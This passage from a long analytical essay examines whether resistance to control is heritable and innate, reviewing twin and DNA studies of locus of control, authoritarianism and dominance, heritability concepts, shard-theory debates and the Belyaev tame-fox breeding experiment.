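| Johansson and colleagues | 141 pairs, 80 and over | Health locus of control | unclear | significant for chance | no figure |
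| Miller and Rose | Very small family study | Rotter's scale | about .30 | no figure | no figure |

Heritability seems to fall with age if one selects certain estimates, from about .50 in teenagers to .47 across adulthood, .30 in late middle age and perhaps less after 80. This could happen even if genetic effects stayed the same, provided that people's lives became more different with age, for example because one twin had a stroke or lost a husband while the other stayed healthy and married.

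But the studies that suggest this decline also used different questionnaires in different countries. The two American estimates, from mostly the same people at the same ages, differ by .37, which is more than the apparent decline between adolescence and late middle age. Differences in reliability could also create a false trend, since 12 forced choices between two statements may measure a belief less accurately than 12 ratings on a seven-point scale.

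Pedersen and colleagues provided a better test by comparing age groups within one study: people under 50, in their fifties, in their sixties and over 70. The heritability of life direction was lower in the oldest group, but those of luck and misfortunes did not differ reliably with age. The researchers found age differences in only two of the 25 personality measures they tested, and one or two would probably appear by chance even if heritability never changed with age. The drop in life direction may be real, since it fits the weak result for people over 80, but there is little evidence for it.

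A reasonable estimate of the heritability of general beliefs about control is about 30% to 50% in adults who answer questions about themselves. This range is based mainly on the American sense of control scale and the two larger Swedish studies, and the lower end is more likely if identical twins influence each other's beliefs. Beliefs about luck and about specific areas of life may be much less heritable. These estimates support calling general beliefs about control moderately heritable, but premise 2 is about resisting control, and these beliefs are only weakly to moderately related to the desire for control.

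### When identical twins differ

In all the studies of adults, non-shared environment accounted for at least half of the variance. Some of this is measurement error, but identical twins also develop real differences in their beliefs. Differences in parental warmth don't seem to be an important reason. PsyPost's *Twins study finds no appreciable effect of parenting on motivation* describes research on young adolescents in which parental warmth had a small positive effect on locus of control in fraternal twins. The effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for intelligence, birth weight and earlier measures of such traits.

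Events in adulthood may matter more. Earlier research on Australians found that locus of control changed little after such events. Nguyen, Schurer and Mitrou (2025), in *The instability of locus of control*, re-examined this with data covering a longer period, which makes smaller effects easier to detect. An earlier version, *The (in)stability of locus of control* (2024), reports that 14 of 20 major life events had a statistically significant effect. Significant effects in a large survey can still be small, so people's beliefs about control could stay fairly stable over several years, but these results make it harder to treat locus of control as fixed after childhood.

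Identical twins who differ in locus of control can also help test whether the belief affects people's lives. People with an internal locus of control tend to do better in several ways, but this could be because they had richer parents or genes that help them at school. Researchers can rule out both explanations by comparing identical twins, who share their parents and genes. If believing in one's own efforts raises income, the twin with the more internal locus should on average earn more.

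Xue, Kidd and colleagues (2020) compared Australian twins in *The role of locus of control in adulthood outcomes*. Across the whole sample, locus of control was related to most of the outcomes they studied. The relationships were similar within pairs of fraternal twins, so having the same parents and childhood home explained little. Within pairs of identical twins, most of the relationships were no longer statistically significant, probably because some of the same genes affect both locus of control and success in adult life, perhaps through abilities or other personality traits.

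However, comparing identical twins makes measurement error a bigger problem. If a scale has a reliability of .80 and identical twins correlate at .30, as in Sweden, error makes up 20% of the variance in people's scores but 29% of the variance in the differences between twins, because subtracting one twin's score from the other's removes what they share but leaves the error. A real effect will therefore look smaller within pairs, and a sample of ordinary size may miss it. The results are good evidence that ordinary surveys exaggerate the benefits of an internal locus, but weaker evidence that it has no benefits.

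Two relationships remained significant within identical pairs. The twin with the more internal locus was more likely to exercise regularly and tended to have a higher-ranking job. Believing that effort pays off may well lead someone to exercise. The job could be as much a cause of the belief as a result of it, since a twin who becomes a manager has more control over her working day than a sister who doesn't.

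## Genetic evidence closest to reactance and desire for control

A search found no twin, adoption or DNA studies that used the Hong scale, the Therapeutic Reactance Scale or the Desirability of Control Scale. Nobody seems to know how heritable reactance or desire for control is as psychologists usually measure them. Premise 2 therefore rests on genetic studies of related traits. The closest are obedience to tradition and authority, dominance over other people, and the temperament of people who score high on reactance scales.

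### Tradition and authority

Auke Tellegen's Multidimensional Personality Questionnaire has 11 main scales. One of them, Traditionalism, measures how strongly people endorse traditional moral and family values. It is part of a broader dimension called Constraint. People high in Constraint describe themselves as cautious, deferential and conventional, and people low in it reject conventional limits on their behaviour.

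*Personality similarity in twins reared apart and together* reports heritabilities of .45 for Traditionalism and .58 for Constraint. Tellegen and his colleagues combined data from 331 pairs of twins who grew up together and 71 pairs who grew up apart. Half of the pairs who grew up apart were separated before they were about ten weeks old. The table shows the correlations between twins' scores on four of the scales.

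| Scale | Identical, apart | Fraternal, apart | Identical, together | Fraternal, together | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditionalism | .53 | .39 | .50 | .47 | .45 |
| Social Potency | .56 | .27 | .65 | .08 | .54 |
| Aggression | .46 | .06 | .43 | .14 | .44 |
| Control | .50 | .03 | .41 | −.06 | .44 |

The heritability estimate of .45 for Traditionalism combines conflicting results. Among twins raised together, identical pairs correlated at .50 and fraternal pairs at .47, so Falconer's formula gives a heritability of only 2(.50 − .47), or .06. But identical twins raised apart correlated at .53, which suggests a heritability of about one-half. The combined estimate has a standard error of .10, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from .25 to .65.

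Tellegen and his colleagues suggest that fraternal twins who grow up together may make each other's values more alike, while identical twins differ little to begin with. Another possible reason is that people tend to marry partners who share their values. When parents resemble each other in a heritable trait, their children often inherit similar variants from both. Fraternal twins then share more than half of the relevant genetic variants, and the twin method underestimates heritability.

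Recent evidence supports the point about marriage. Christian Kandler, Jana Instinske and Edward Bell studied 1,440 German families, including 1,198 complete twin pairs, for *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for obeying authority and following social conventions. According to Petrova (2026), in *Family environments shape authoritarian traits differently than dominance preferences*, parents who favoured conformity tended to have partners who did too. These parents passed on their genes and also raised their children in homes that encouraged obedience. Both additive and non-additive genetic effects contributed to differences in authoritarianism.

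*Authoritarianism revisited* (1999) casts doubt on the influence of the home. Features of people's childhood homes were related to their authoritarianism if biological relatives had raised them, but not if they were adopted. This is what one would expect if children from strict homes tend to be obedient mainly because they share genes with their parents. However, the researchers measured the homes with questionnaires and life histories, which may have missed the features that mattered.

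The Pew Research Center describes another twin study, by Funk and colleagues, in which genes accounted for 48% of the differences in authoritarian beliefs. People rated 15 statements, one of them about the country's need for "free thinkers, who will have the courage to stand up against traditional ways". Agreeing with this statement resembles reactance, but it is an opinion about society. Someone can admire free thinkers and still do whatever her manager asks, or want stricter courts and still be furious when a planning officer tells her where to put a barn.

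Some researchers think a tendency to obey underlies these opinions. An abstract reproduced by Bownds (2014) describes a test of this idea on twins who grew up in different homes. The twins completed scales of authoritarianism, conservatism and religious fundamentalism, and a single heritable factor best explained the overlap between the three. The researchers had predicted such a factor and interpreted it as obedience to traditional authorities. But all three scales measure beliefs, and the study did not test whether the twins actually obeyed anyone. The factor could equally be a liking for order or for old customs.

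Norwegian twin data also suggest that the genes that influence political attitudes like authoritarianism are mostly different from those that influence the Big Five. Reactance overlaps considerably with agreeableness, a Big Five trait, so it may share little of its genetics with authoritarianism. This weakens the case for inferring the heritability of reactance from the roughly 50% heritability of obedience-related attitudes.

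### Dominance and a misleading label

Social Potency is probably the closest substitute for desire for control. Tellegen and his colleagues link it to a dimension that theories of social behaviour sometimes call control, which runs from dominance to submissiveness. A high scorer would probably agree with the Desirability of Control Scale's item about preferring to lead. But the Social Potency scale would miss someone who wants to run her own life without running other people's.

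The heritability of Social Potency was .54, and the genetic effects seem to be largely non-additive. Identical twins who grew up together correlated at .65 and fraternal twins at only .08, which gives an impossible heritability of 114% under Falconer's formula. In the researchers' model, the genetic effects in fraternal twins correlated at only about .05, instead of the .50 expected from additive effects. Taken literally, this means dominant parents would be hardly more likely than others to have dominant children, even though more than half of the variance is genetic. But the margin of error is wide, and the true correlation could be close to .50.

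There are few other studies to check this result against. Briley and Derringer (2024) studied dominance and assertiveness in a survey that included 1,914 American twins, and they note that there has been little genetic research on this area of personality.

Despite its name, the Control scale in Tellegen's questionnaire, which has a heritability of .44, measures caution and planning rather than desire for control. The scale was previously named Impulsivity, and Tellegen reversed the scoring when he renamed it. It belongs to the Constraint factor, whose high scorers tend to be deferential, so a reactant person might well score low on Control.

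Other substitutes match parts of what reactance scales measure. Aggression, which is relevant because several Hong items are about anger, had a heritability of .44. The most reactant group of Portuguese pupils was very high in novelty seeking and low in persistence. *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* gives heritabilities of .44 for novelty seeking and .52 for persistence, based on 831 pairs. The heritability of cooperativeness, which is close to agreeableness, was .38, and the shared environment accounted for another .21 of the variance.

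Averaging these estimates would not give the heritability of reactance. Temperament accounted for only 16% of the variance in the Portuguese pupils' Hong scores, so even if temperament were entirely genetic, that would not show how much of the other 84% is genetic.

Twin studies of defiant children, or of adults who value autonomy at work, would have similar problems. A child may refuse to put her shoes on because she is tired, and an adult may want autonomy because his boss is incompetent. To find out whether the genes that influence these traits also influence reactance, researchers would need to measure reactance and at least one of the other traits in the same twins. They could then check, for example, whether one twin's defiance predicts the other's reactance better in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs.

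### What DNA studies find

A genome-wide association study tests whether each of millions of single-letter differences in people's DNA is associated with a trait. According to a guide from Rutgers, each difference usually has a very small association with the trait and does not necessarily cause it.

A polygenic score adds up the genetic variants a person carries, giving more weight to those with stronger associations in a genome-wide association study. Researchers can test how well the score predicts the trait in people who were not in that study.

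No such study has measured reactance. The largest one on personality, *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (Nature, September 2026), combines data from 46 groups of participants, with 611,037 to 1.14 million people for each Big Five trait. Common genetic variants explained 4.8% to 9.3% of the variance, depending on the trait.

A 2025 version of the paper, *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study* (Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues), gives separate figures for the five traits: 4.8% for agreeableness, 7.1% for conscientiousness, 7.4% for openness, 8.3% for neuroticism and 9.3% for extraversion. The low figure for agreeableness matters most here because that trait has the strongest known link to reactance.

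The heritability estimate for agreeableness is so low partly because its genetic associations varied more between countries and questionnaires than those of the other traits. When researchers pool the data, the effects of variants that matter in only some groups are partly lost. When Schwaba and colleagues instead estimated heritability within each group and averaged the results, the estimates rose to 7.4% for agreeableness and 10.6% for extraversion. Nature Asia (2026) probably took its range of 7.4% to 10.6% for the published study from these estimates. Reactance might have the same problem, because small changes in the Finnish translation of the Hong scale shifted people's answers.

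Individual genetic variants have tiny effects. A typical variant associated with extraversion would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 50.35th. Schwaba and colleagues estimate that each Big Five trait depends on the equivalent of about 16,000 independent common variants.

Polygenic scores therefore predict very little about individuals. They accounted for 3.6% of the variance in extraversion and 1.0% in agreeableness. Guessing from these scores which of two people is more agreeable would be right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

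The associations do seem to reflect genetic effects, though. Chance determines which of their parents' variants each fraternal twin inherits, so comparing the two removes most effects of the family they share. The polygenic scores predicted personality differences between fraternal twins as well as they predicted differences between unrelated people. For educational attainment, predictions within families are only about 60% as strong as those between unrelated people, because part of the apparent genetic effect comes from the home environment.

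The study's results don't fully rule out simple social processes by which parents directly shape their children's personality, although Michel Nivard, one of the study's leaders, told Live Science that the team had basically done so. A referee in the published *Peer Review File* (2026) pointed out that neurotic parents might make their children less neurotic in reaction to them, which could cancel out another bias and hide both. Something similar could happen with reactance if controlling parents pass on a dislike of being managed but also teach their children to give in.

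The same referee thought the team had given too little weight to differences between age groups. The genetic correlation between neuroticism in young and old people was only .33. Many of the genes that make people anxious at 20 may therefore not do so at 70. If reactance is similar, a genetic study of students may have little to do with resistance to control in later life.

### Why twin estimates are so much higher

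According to Live Science, twin studies usually estimate the heritability of personality at about 50%, at least five times the DNA-based estimates. Geneticists call this kind of gap "missing heritability", and it has several possible causes.

Measurement error accounts for some of the gap between the DNA and twin estimates. Many large DNA studies use short questionnaires, and Schwaba and colleagues found that more consistent questionnaires gave higher heritabilities. They estimated a heritability of 10.5% to 16.2% for a questionnaire with no measurement error. Another referee objected that perfect measurement doesn't exist and suggested adjusting to a reliability of about .80 instead. The published paper reports 9.3% to 13.3% for questionnaires of typical reliability. Twin estimates also come from imperfect questionnaires, so the published range is the fairer comparison. It is still only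 about a fifth to a quarter of the twin figure.

Small samples are not a good explanation for the low personality estimates either. Brent Roberts, a psychologist who was not involved in the research, told Live Science that DNA estimates for many traits have risen as studies have grown. Those for personality have stayed low even with a million people.

The rare variants that DNA studies miss probably account for part of the gap, but family studies limit how much. If additive effects of common and rare variants together accounted for 50% of the variance in personality, the scores of parents and children should correlate at about .25, and so should those of siblings. Tellegen and his colleagues cite two studies in which the parent-child correlations were about .15 and .12 and the sibling correlations were .20 and .10.

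These numbers allow a rough estimate of the additive effects. In the first study, adoptive parents and children correlated at .04 and adoptive siblings at .07, presumably because of their shared homes. Subtracting these figures and doubling the remainders gives heritabilities of .22 and .26. Doubling the correlations from the second study gives .24 and .20. All additive effects together may therefore account for about 20% to 26% of the variance. Rare variants could roughly double the DNA estimates but would still leave them far below 50%. (The true additive share could be somewhat higher, because parents and children take the tests at different ages.)

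The main dispute is about the remaining 25 or so percentage points. In *Heritability*, Byrnes attributes most of the gap for personality to non-additive effects, which standard DNA studies don't count. He thinks the gap for height, by contrast, mostly reflects the limits of current DNA studies. Social Potency, Aggression and Control fit his view well, since fraternal twins were much less than half as alike as identical twins on all three. The Swedish study found the same pattern for novelty seeking (correlations of .45 for identical twins and .14 for fraternal twins) and persistence (.56 and .11).

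Others think that twin and family studies exaggerate the influence of genes. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, an essay on recent research, reports that models with only additive effects generally fitted data on relatives very well. Comparing relatives gave an average heritability of 41% to 42%, while methods that better separate genes from environment gave about 30%. The essay attributes the difference to environments that close relatives share. These are averages over many traits, so personality could be an exception.

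Twins who grew up apart provide the best evidence against the idea that shared environments explain why twins have similar personalities. Across the 11 scales in Tellegen's questionnaire, the median correlation was .49 for identical twins who grew up apart and .52 for those who grew up together. If shared environments produced much of the similarity, separation should have reduced it more. But only 44 pairs of identical twins had grown up apart, and some of the separated twins had regular contact as children.

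Nivard's suggestion that twins may rate themselves as similar for reasons unrelated to genes is harder to assess. In the Estonian data, the genetic variants associated with people's own ratings were mostly the same as those associated with ratings by people close to them, so the DNA findings can't be only about self-image. Twins' ratings could still be biased, because the bias would come from being a twin and most people in the DNA studies are not twins.

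Non-additive effects seem to better explain at least part of the gap, because they account for both the low correlations between ordinary relatives and the similarity of identical twins who grew up apart. Twin studies probably also exaggerate heritability somewhat, which could explain part of the gap.

### A plausible range for reactance

If reactance is an ordinary personality trait, a study that gave the Hong scale to a few thousand pairs of twins would probably find a heritability of about .45. The scales in Tellegen's questionnaire have an average heritability of .48 and a typical internal consistency of .85. Dividing the first by the second gives about .56 for a trait measured without error, and the Hong scale's lower consistency of .80 would reduce this to .45. Some related measures have lower heritabilities, such as .38 for cooperativeness and .30 for locus of control in Sweden, so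 a result between .30 and .50 would be unsurprising. The same range is reasonable for desire for control, whose questionnaire is about as consistent.

The true heritability of reactance could be lower than a twin study would report. If twin studies greatly exaggerate genetic influence, correlations between non-twin relatives are a better guide, and its heritability may be about 20%. Either way, a DNA study of common variants would probably find only 5% to 10%.

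A fair range for heritability is therefore 20% to 50%. "Substantially genetic" reasonably describes the upper half of this range, but at 20%, four-fifths of the differences between people would come from other sources, including measurement error. The range would be narrower if geneticists agreed on how far to trust the twin estimates.

It is also wide because reactance scores mix different tendencies. Ruth's anger at rules and Omar's enjoyment of contradicting people could differ in heritability as much as the Swedish twins' beliefs about misfortune and luck did. The heritability of the total score would then depend on how many items of each kind the scale has.

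A single twin study would leave some of this uncertainty. With 1,000 identical and 1,000 fraternal pairs, a heritability estimate of 45% from Falconer's formula would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Researchers would also need to test the twins' parents, and preferably some adopted children, to find out how much of the genetic effect was additive.

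## Whether a heritable difference reveals an adjustable innate setting

Suppose a large twin study using the Hong scale found a heritability of .45. Part of the difference between Ruth and Daniel would then probably come from their genes. Premise 3 is the further claim that these genes act by giving Ruth a stronger innate drive against being controlled. Premise 4 is that somebody could weaken this drive without changing much else about her. A heritability estimate can't establish either premise, because it contains no information about what the genes do.

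### Heritable and innate

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* calls the common reading of "heritable" as "inborn" a "vulgar fallacy" and gives two examples. In a population of clones, every trait has a heritability of zero because there are no genetic differences, but a man's intelligence wouldn't change from innate to acquired if he went to live among his clones. Giving every child in a town equal schooling raises the heritability of IQ there, but it doesn't make intelligence more innate. A drive against being controlled could likewise be innate and add nothing to heritability, if everyone had it at the same strength.

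The reverse is possible too. *Heritability* quotes an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks, who imagined a society that despises children with red hair. Their mothers don't feed them properly, other children bully them, and schools discriminate against them, so they may grow up with low IQ scores. Genes for red hair would then look like genes for low IQ.

Something similar could happen with reactance. Suppose that adults and older children order short boys about more than tall ones, and that the short boys come to resent it. Height is highly heritable, so reactance would be heritable too, even if every boy started life with the same drives. Studying twins raised apart wouldn't solve this problem, because identical twins are about the same height wherever they grow up. Comparing the DNA of brothers wouldn't solve it either, because the shorter brother would get more orders.

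A genetic effect that depends on other people or on circumstances can still work through an innate drive. Byrnes gives the example of a gene that causes obesity by making people hungry all the time. The gene causes obesity only where food is plentiful, but hunger is a clear example of an innate drive. The hunger gene changes what a person finds rewarding, whereas the genes for height change how others treat that person. Premise 3 requires a gene of the first kind, but both kinds raise heritability.

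Heritability is therefore very weak evidence for premise 3. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that people differ genetically in a drive against control. If people do differ in this way, a good twin study would have, say, a 98% chance of finding that reactance is heritable. If they don't, the chance might still be 93%, because genes that affect temper, looks and intelligence would probably make reactance heritable anyway. Finding that reactance is heritable should then raise the 50% to about 51%.

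### From genes to basic traits to behaviour

In *Heritability*, Byrnes proposes that genes affect behaviour in two steps. First, many gene variants each push a basic trait slightly up or down, and these small effects roughly add up. The basic traits then combine, often in ways that aren't additive, to produce what researchers measure, such as behaviour, psychiatric diagnoses and answers to questionnaires.

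Sports injuries are one of his examples. Thrill-seeking and weak bones may multiply each other's effect on injury risk, since weak bones matter much more to someone who jumps off things. If 1,000 variants affect thrill-seeking and another 1,000 affect bone strength, a million pairs of variants interact. Each pair's effect is far too small for researchers to detect, and the two genes in a pair might never be active in the same part of the body.

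People can also reach the same result for unrelated reasons. Byrnes thinks clinicians diagnose antisocial personality disorder in two rather different groups: people with an anger problem and people with unusually low arousal. Similarly, one marriage may end because of affairs and another because one partner was depressed.

Ruth and Omar, who got the same total on the Hong scale, could be an example of this. Suppose, for illustration, that four basic traits produce reactance, and that each is entirely genetic and averages 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. A dislike of being pushed has more effect in people with a quick temper, so we multiply those two scores. A love of argument has more effect in people who don't mind disapproval, so we multiply those two as well. A person's reactance is the sum of the two products.

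| | Dislike of being pushed | Quick temper | Love of argument | Indifference to disapproval | Reactance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 64 + 4 = 68 |
| Omar | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 4 + 64 = 68 |
| Average person | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 + 25 = 50 |

If Ruth had an identical twin, the twin would also score 68. But if Ruth and Omar had children, the children would on average be halfway between their parents on each trait. They would have four fives and a reactance of 50, which is average for the population, even though both parents are very reactant and genes determine everything. If Ruth instead had children with a man just like her, they would average 68. This is one way a trait's broad-sense heritability could be much higher than its narrow-sense heritability. Low correlations between fraternal twins suggest that some personality traits have this gap.

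The example also bears on premise 4. If a drug halved people's dislike of being pushed, Ruth's reactance would fall from 68 to 36, but Omar's would fall only from 68 to 66. Premise 3 would be roughly true of Ruth but false of Omar, and nobody could tell from their total scores which of them the drug would help.

### Chess players with different rewards

The four traits in this example were arbitrary. Byrnes has another thought experiment in which all the differences are in innate rewards, as premise 3 requires. Byrnes imagines a species of programs like AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The programs inherit different reward functions but are otherwise identical. One gets a point for checkmate. Another gets that point plus a tenth of a point for each enemy piece on the right side of the board at the end of the game. A third gets nothing for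 checkmate and a point for capturing the enemy queen. Each program develops by playing 40 million games.

Identical twins in this species would play very similarly, because they had the same rewards and both became good at getting them. If one often lured out the enemy bishop in a certain kind of position, so would the other. Across the species, though, this habit would have no simple relationship to the rewards. It might help programs with very different rewards, yet be useless to a program whose rewards differed only slightly from those of one it helped. The habit would therefore have high broad-sense heritability but almost zero narrow-sense heritability.

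This supports premise 3 in one respect, since differences in innate rewards alone can make behaviour highly heritable. But it also suggests that people could easily misidentify the reward. A researcher who found that luring out the bishop was heritable might look for a drive to lure out bishops, even though no such drive exists. Resisting orders could be a similar habit. Ruth might find defiance worthwhile in an office like hers because she wants respect, hates interruptions, or cares a lot about finishing her work.

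The chess comparison is imperfect because a reactance questionnaire covers many situations, which makes it more like a summary of a player's style than a single move. If a chess program were rewarded for keeping its own pieces free to move, this would probably be visible across thousands of games, even if no single move revealed it. Broad traits may therefore reflect innate rewards more closely than narrow habits do. But Byrnes's chess programs differ only in their rewards, while people also differ in strength, memory, energy and looks, all of which affect what they learn to do.

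### Whether anyone can trace the causes

Eric Turkheimer, a leading behaviour geneticist, doubts that researchers will find the steps between genes and behaviour. He argues that "individual differences in complex human characteristics do not, in general, have causes", whether genetic or environmental. He compares development to a ball falling through a board full of pins into one of several bins. If one bin is divorce, particular pins may affect the chance that the ball lands there, but none directly causes that outcome. He concludes that "there is nothing down there to fix", so science will never be able to prevent unhappy marriages.

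Outcomes on such a board can still be heritable. Turkheimer compares identical twins to balls falling through two identical boards, and fraternal twins to balls falling through boards that share half their pins. The balls on identical boards will land in the same bin much more often. He can therefore accept that identical twins are remarkably alike while denying that anyone could find a gene or a drive that explains the similarity.

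The history of the field gives him some support. Byrnes reports that large studies failed to confirm any of the individual "candidate genes" that researchers had once picked out for depression and many other conditions. Turkheimer (2016), in *Weak Genetic Explanation 20 Years Later*, agrees with other behaviour geneticists that many of the field's discoveries are robust, but says that more specific claims about how genes affect behavioural development have failed to replicate. *Why Is It Hard to Find Genes …* confirmed several known associations between genes and physical traits, but found only two with behavioural traits that met the usual standard of significance. The researchers thought that long, nonlinear chains of causes probably connect genes to behaviour. Much larger studies have since found many more associations with personality, but each is tiny, and none has identified a drive.

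Byrnes thinks Turkheimer gives up too soon. The genetic effects on many traits, such as height, are mostly additive, and adult identical twins are clearly similar even when they grew up with different families in different cities. Byrnes wouldn't expect either fact if development were hopelessly complex. Under his own two-step model, researchers could eventually identify at least some of the basic traits.

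His point about twins seems weaker than his point about height. Turkheimer's boards also make identical twins similar if most of the pins are genetic. The success with height is a problem for a claim about all complex characteristics, but Byrnes himself thinks that simple addition fails for personality. Turkheimer's wording is also stronger than his argument requires. As a reader of his post objected, a cause still exists even if its effects can get lost in a complicated network, so Ruth's reaction to the lunch rule had causes even if no one can ever list them.

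Genetic data could help settle this. If the same variants raise the risk of several outcomes, always in the same proportions, they probably act through something the outcomes have in common. If the variants associated with reactance were also associated with shouting at other drivers and losing patience in queues, that would suggest a quick temper. If they were instead associated with disliking uniforms, seat belts and long contracts, but not with anger, a drive against being controlled would be more plausible. Byrnes expects such studies to provide useful hints rather than complete explanations, which seems about right.

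### Heritable values and learning

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller has argued that heritability reveals more than this about how people come to want things. He was criticising shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022. According to this theory, most circuits in the brain start out more or less random, and people learn their values under the influence of relatively simple innate rewards. Miller thought this was too close to the old blank-slate view of the mind. He pointed out that political values are about 40% heritable, and that religious, moral and even food preferences are heritable too.

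Miller also pointed out that the heritability of some traits rises with age. The heritability of intelligence, for example, is about 20% in infancy and about 80% in adulthood. He argued that if genes only set up a few rewards before birth and experience did the rest, heritability should fall as people grow up.

Pope replied that the theory is about how genes influence values, not how much, and that he would have guessed a heritability of about 50% anyway. He added that heritability need not fall with age, because innate rewards keep acting throughout life. He compared this to training an AI by trial and error. The program acts at random at first, whatever its reward function, but the longer it trains, the more its behaviour depends on its rewards.

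Byrnes gave a human version in which Alice's innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but she never hears any in her sheltered childhood. As an adult, she meets more people and reads more, and some of the arguments for authoritarianism strike her as obviously right. Her genes affect her politics only after she has had the chance to learn about politics.

These replies are convincing on their main point, that values can be both heritable and learned. Miller's figures therefore can't refute a theory of learning or establish that a particular value is innate. The genes could have affected Alice's rewards, but they could also have affected how anxious she is or which people she gets on with.

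The two sides also disagreed about what an innate drive can respond to, which matters more for premise 3. Pope and Turner doubt that genes could directly make people afraid of death. The human genome has roughly 25,000 genes, while the brain has about 100 trillion connections. People have to learn what death is, and the cells that come to represent the idea probably differ from one brain to the next, so it is hard to see how genes could connect those cells to fear in advance.

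Miller called this a failure of imagination. Genes build hands even though nobody can follow all the steps in that process either. He also noted that animals can avoid death without any concept of it. Jumping spiders, for example, have extra backward-facing eyes that detect predators.

Being controlled, like death, is an abstract idea. Genes could perhaps build in a dislike of being physically held down, or of someone looming overhead and shouting. But the lunch rule arrived as a message to the whole office. Before Ruth could resent it, she had to understand the words, recognise the manager's authority and see that the rule applied to her. If an innate drive was involved, learning must have connected it to that understanding. Byrnes believes that innate rewards could make defiant thoughts pleasant in themselves and that researchers can eventually work out how, but he says the answer is convoluted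 and not yet known.

Premise 4 is hard to judge until someone finds that answer. Suppose the innate part is a dislike of physical restraint, and experience extends it to rules and managers. Weakening that innate dislike might make Ruth calmer about lunch, but she might also fight back less if somebody grabbed her in the street.

### Breeding for a different average

Selective breeding offers the best reason to think that resistance to control is adjustable. A breeder can change an animal's temperament without knowing anything about its drives, and a simple formula, the breeder's equation, predicts how quickly:

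*R* = *h*² × *S*

*S* is the difference between the trait average of the animals chosen as parents and that of their whole generation. *R* is the resulting change in the trait average from that generation to the next. *h*² must be the narrow-sense heritability, because parents pass on individual gene variants but break up most of the combinations they carry.

Reactance can serve as a numerical example, although selectively breeding people would be unethical. Suppose the average Hong score is 42 and the chosen parents average 34, so *S* is −8. With a narrow-sense heritability of .20, *R* is .20 × −8 = −1.6, and the children average 40.4. After five generations with the same heritability and equally strict selection, the average would have fallen by 8 points to 34, the same as the first set of chosen parents.

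If the broad-sense heritability were .45, a breeder who used it by mistake would predict a fall of 3.6 points in the first generation, more than twice the actual fall.

Twin correlations put limits on narrow-sense heritability, the additive share of the variance. A reader and Byrnes derived these limits in the comments on *Heritability*, assuming that shared environment has no effect and that people don't choose partners who are genetically like themselves. Fraternal twins share half of the additive effects and between none and a quarter of the non-additive ones, so the additive share must be at least 4*r*DZ − *r*MZ and at most 2*r*DZ.

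For locus of control in Sweden, the correlations of .30 and .10 give an additive share between .10 and .20. For Social Potency, the dominance scale in Tellegen's questionnaire, the correlations for twins who grew up together were .65 and .08. These give an upper limit of .16 and a negative lower limit, which can be treated as zero. If these correlations are accurate, selective breeding would reduce dominance less than a third as fast as the published heritability of .54 suggests. Reactance could be similar, but there are no twin data to test this.

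### Tame foxes and attentive puppies

The most famous experiment of this kind began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started breeding silver foxes from fur farms for tameness. According to his colleague Lyudmila Trut, who later ran the project, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, and recorded whether it fled, bit or came closer. Usually no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females went on to breed.

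Trut put the genetic share of the variation in foxes' defensive reactions to people at about 35%. If tameness follows a bell curve, the top 5% of males average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean and the top 20% of females 1.40, so the parents average 1.73. If all of the 35% is additive, the breeder's equation gives

*R* = .35 × 1.73 = 0.61 standard deviations per generation.

After five generations, the average fox would be tamer than all but about one in 800 of the original foxes. This calculation is idealised because selection uses up some of the genetic variation it depends on, but the real foxes did change quickly. By the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. These "elite" pups made up 18% of the tenth generation and 35% of the twentieth.

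The researchers bred both tame and aggressive lines of foxes. When they transferred embryos between tame and aggressive mothers, the pups behaved like their genetic parents, so upbringing is a poor explanation for the difference in behaviour.

Pope took the foxes as evidence that animals differ genetically in their innate rewards, since otherwise there would have been nothing to select. This is plausible, but breeding may have changed when foxes learn about people at least as much as how rewarding they find them. Ordinary farm foxes begin to show fear of new things at about six weeks of age, and the tame foxes at nine weeks or later, so the tame pups have longer to get used to people.

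Many other traits changed too. After 12 generations, the tame foxes' levels of stress hormones were little more than half those of ordinary farm foxes, and later halved again. The tame foxes also reached sexual maturity about a month earlier and had slightly larger litters. About 12% of them had a white star on the head, compared with fewer than 1% of farm foxes. The share with tails that curled like a dog's rose from under 1% to about 9%. Floppy ears, which feature in most popular accounts, hardly became more common (from 0.17% to 0.23%).

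It is unclear how many of these changes came from the genes for tameness. Kathryn Lord and her colleagues traced the foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where breeders had already been selecting foxes for decades, and found that some of the supposedly new features existed there before Belyaev began. Others may have spread by chance, because the tame line descended from relatively few animals. This matters for premise 4 because, if white stars spread by chance, changing only the mechanism behind tameness would not produce them. The lower stress hormones are much more likely to be part of that mechanism.

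Dogs provide similar evidence about attention to people. Emily Bray and her colleagues tested 375 retriever puppies, about eight weeks old, from a charity that breeds assistance dogs. In one task, a person pointed to the cup that hid food. In another, she talked to the puppy in a high voice while the researchers timed how long it looked at her. They used the puppies' pedigrees to estimate heritability from how alike relatives were, and it was about 43% for both tasks. By the breeder's equation, breeding the most attentive dogs should produce noticeably more attentive puppies.

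Neither experiment measured resistance to control. A tame fox likes people or isn't afraid of them, and a puppy that looks where someone is pointing may simply want the food. Brian Hare and his colleagues found that the tame foxes' pups were better than ordinary fox pups at using human gestures to find food, although nobody had bred them for it. Less fearful pups may have paid more attention to the person. This is another sign that other traits changed along with tameness.

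### A shifted average and a known knob

Breeding works so well partly because the breeder doesn't need to know what causes a trait. Belyaev could choose the tamest pups without knowing whether they were tame because they felt little fear, enjoyed company or were slow to notice danger, and let all of these tendencies change together.

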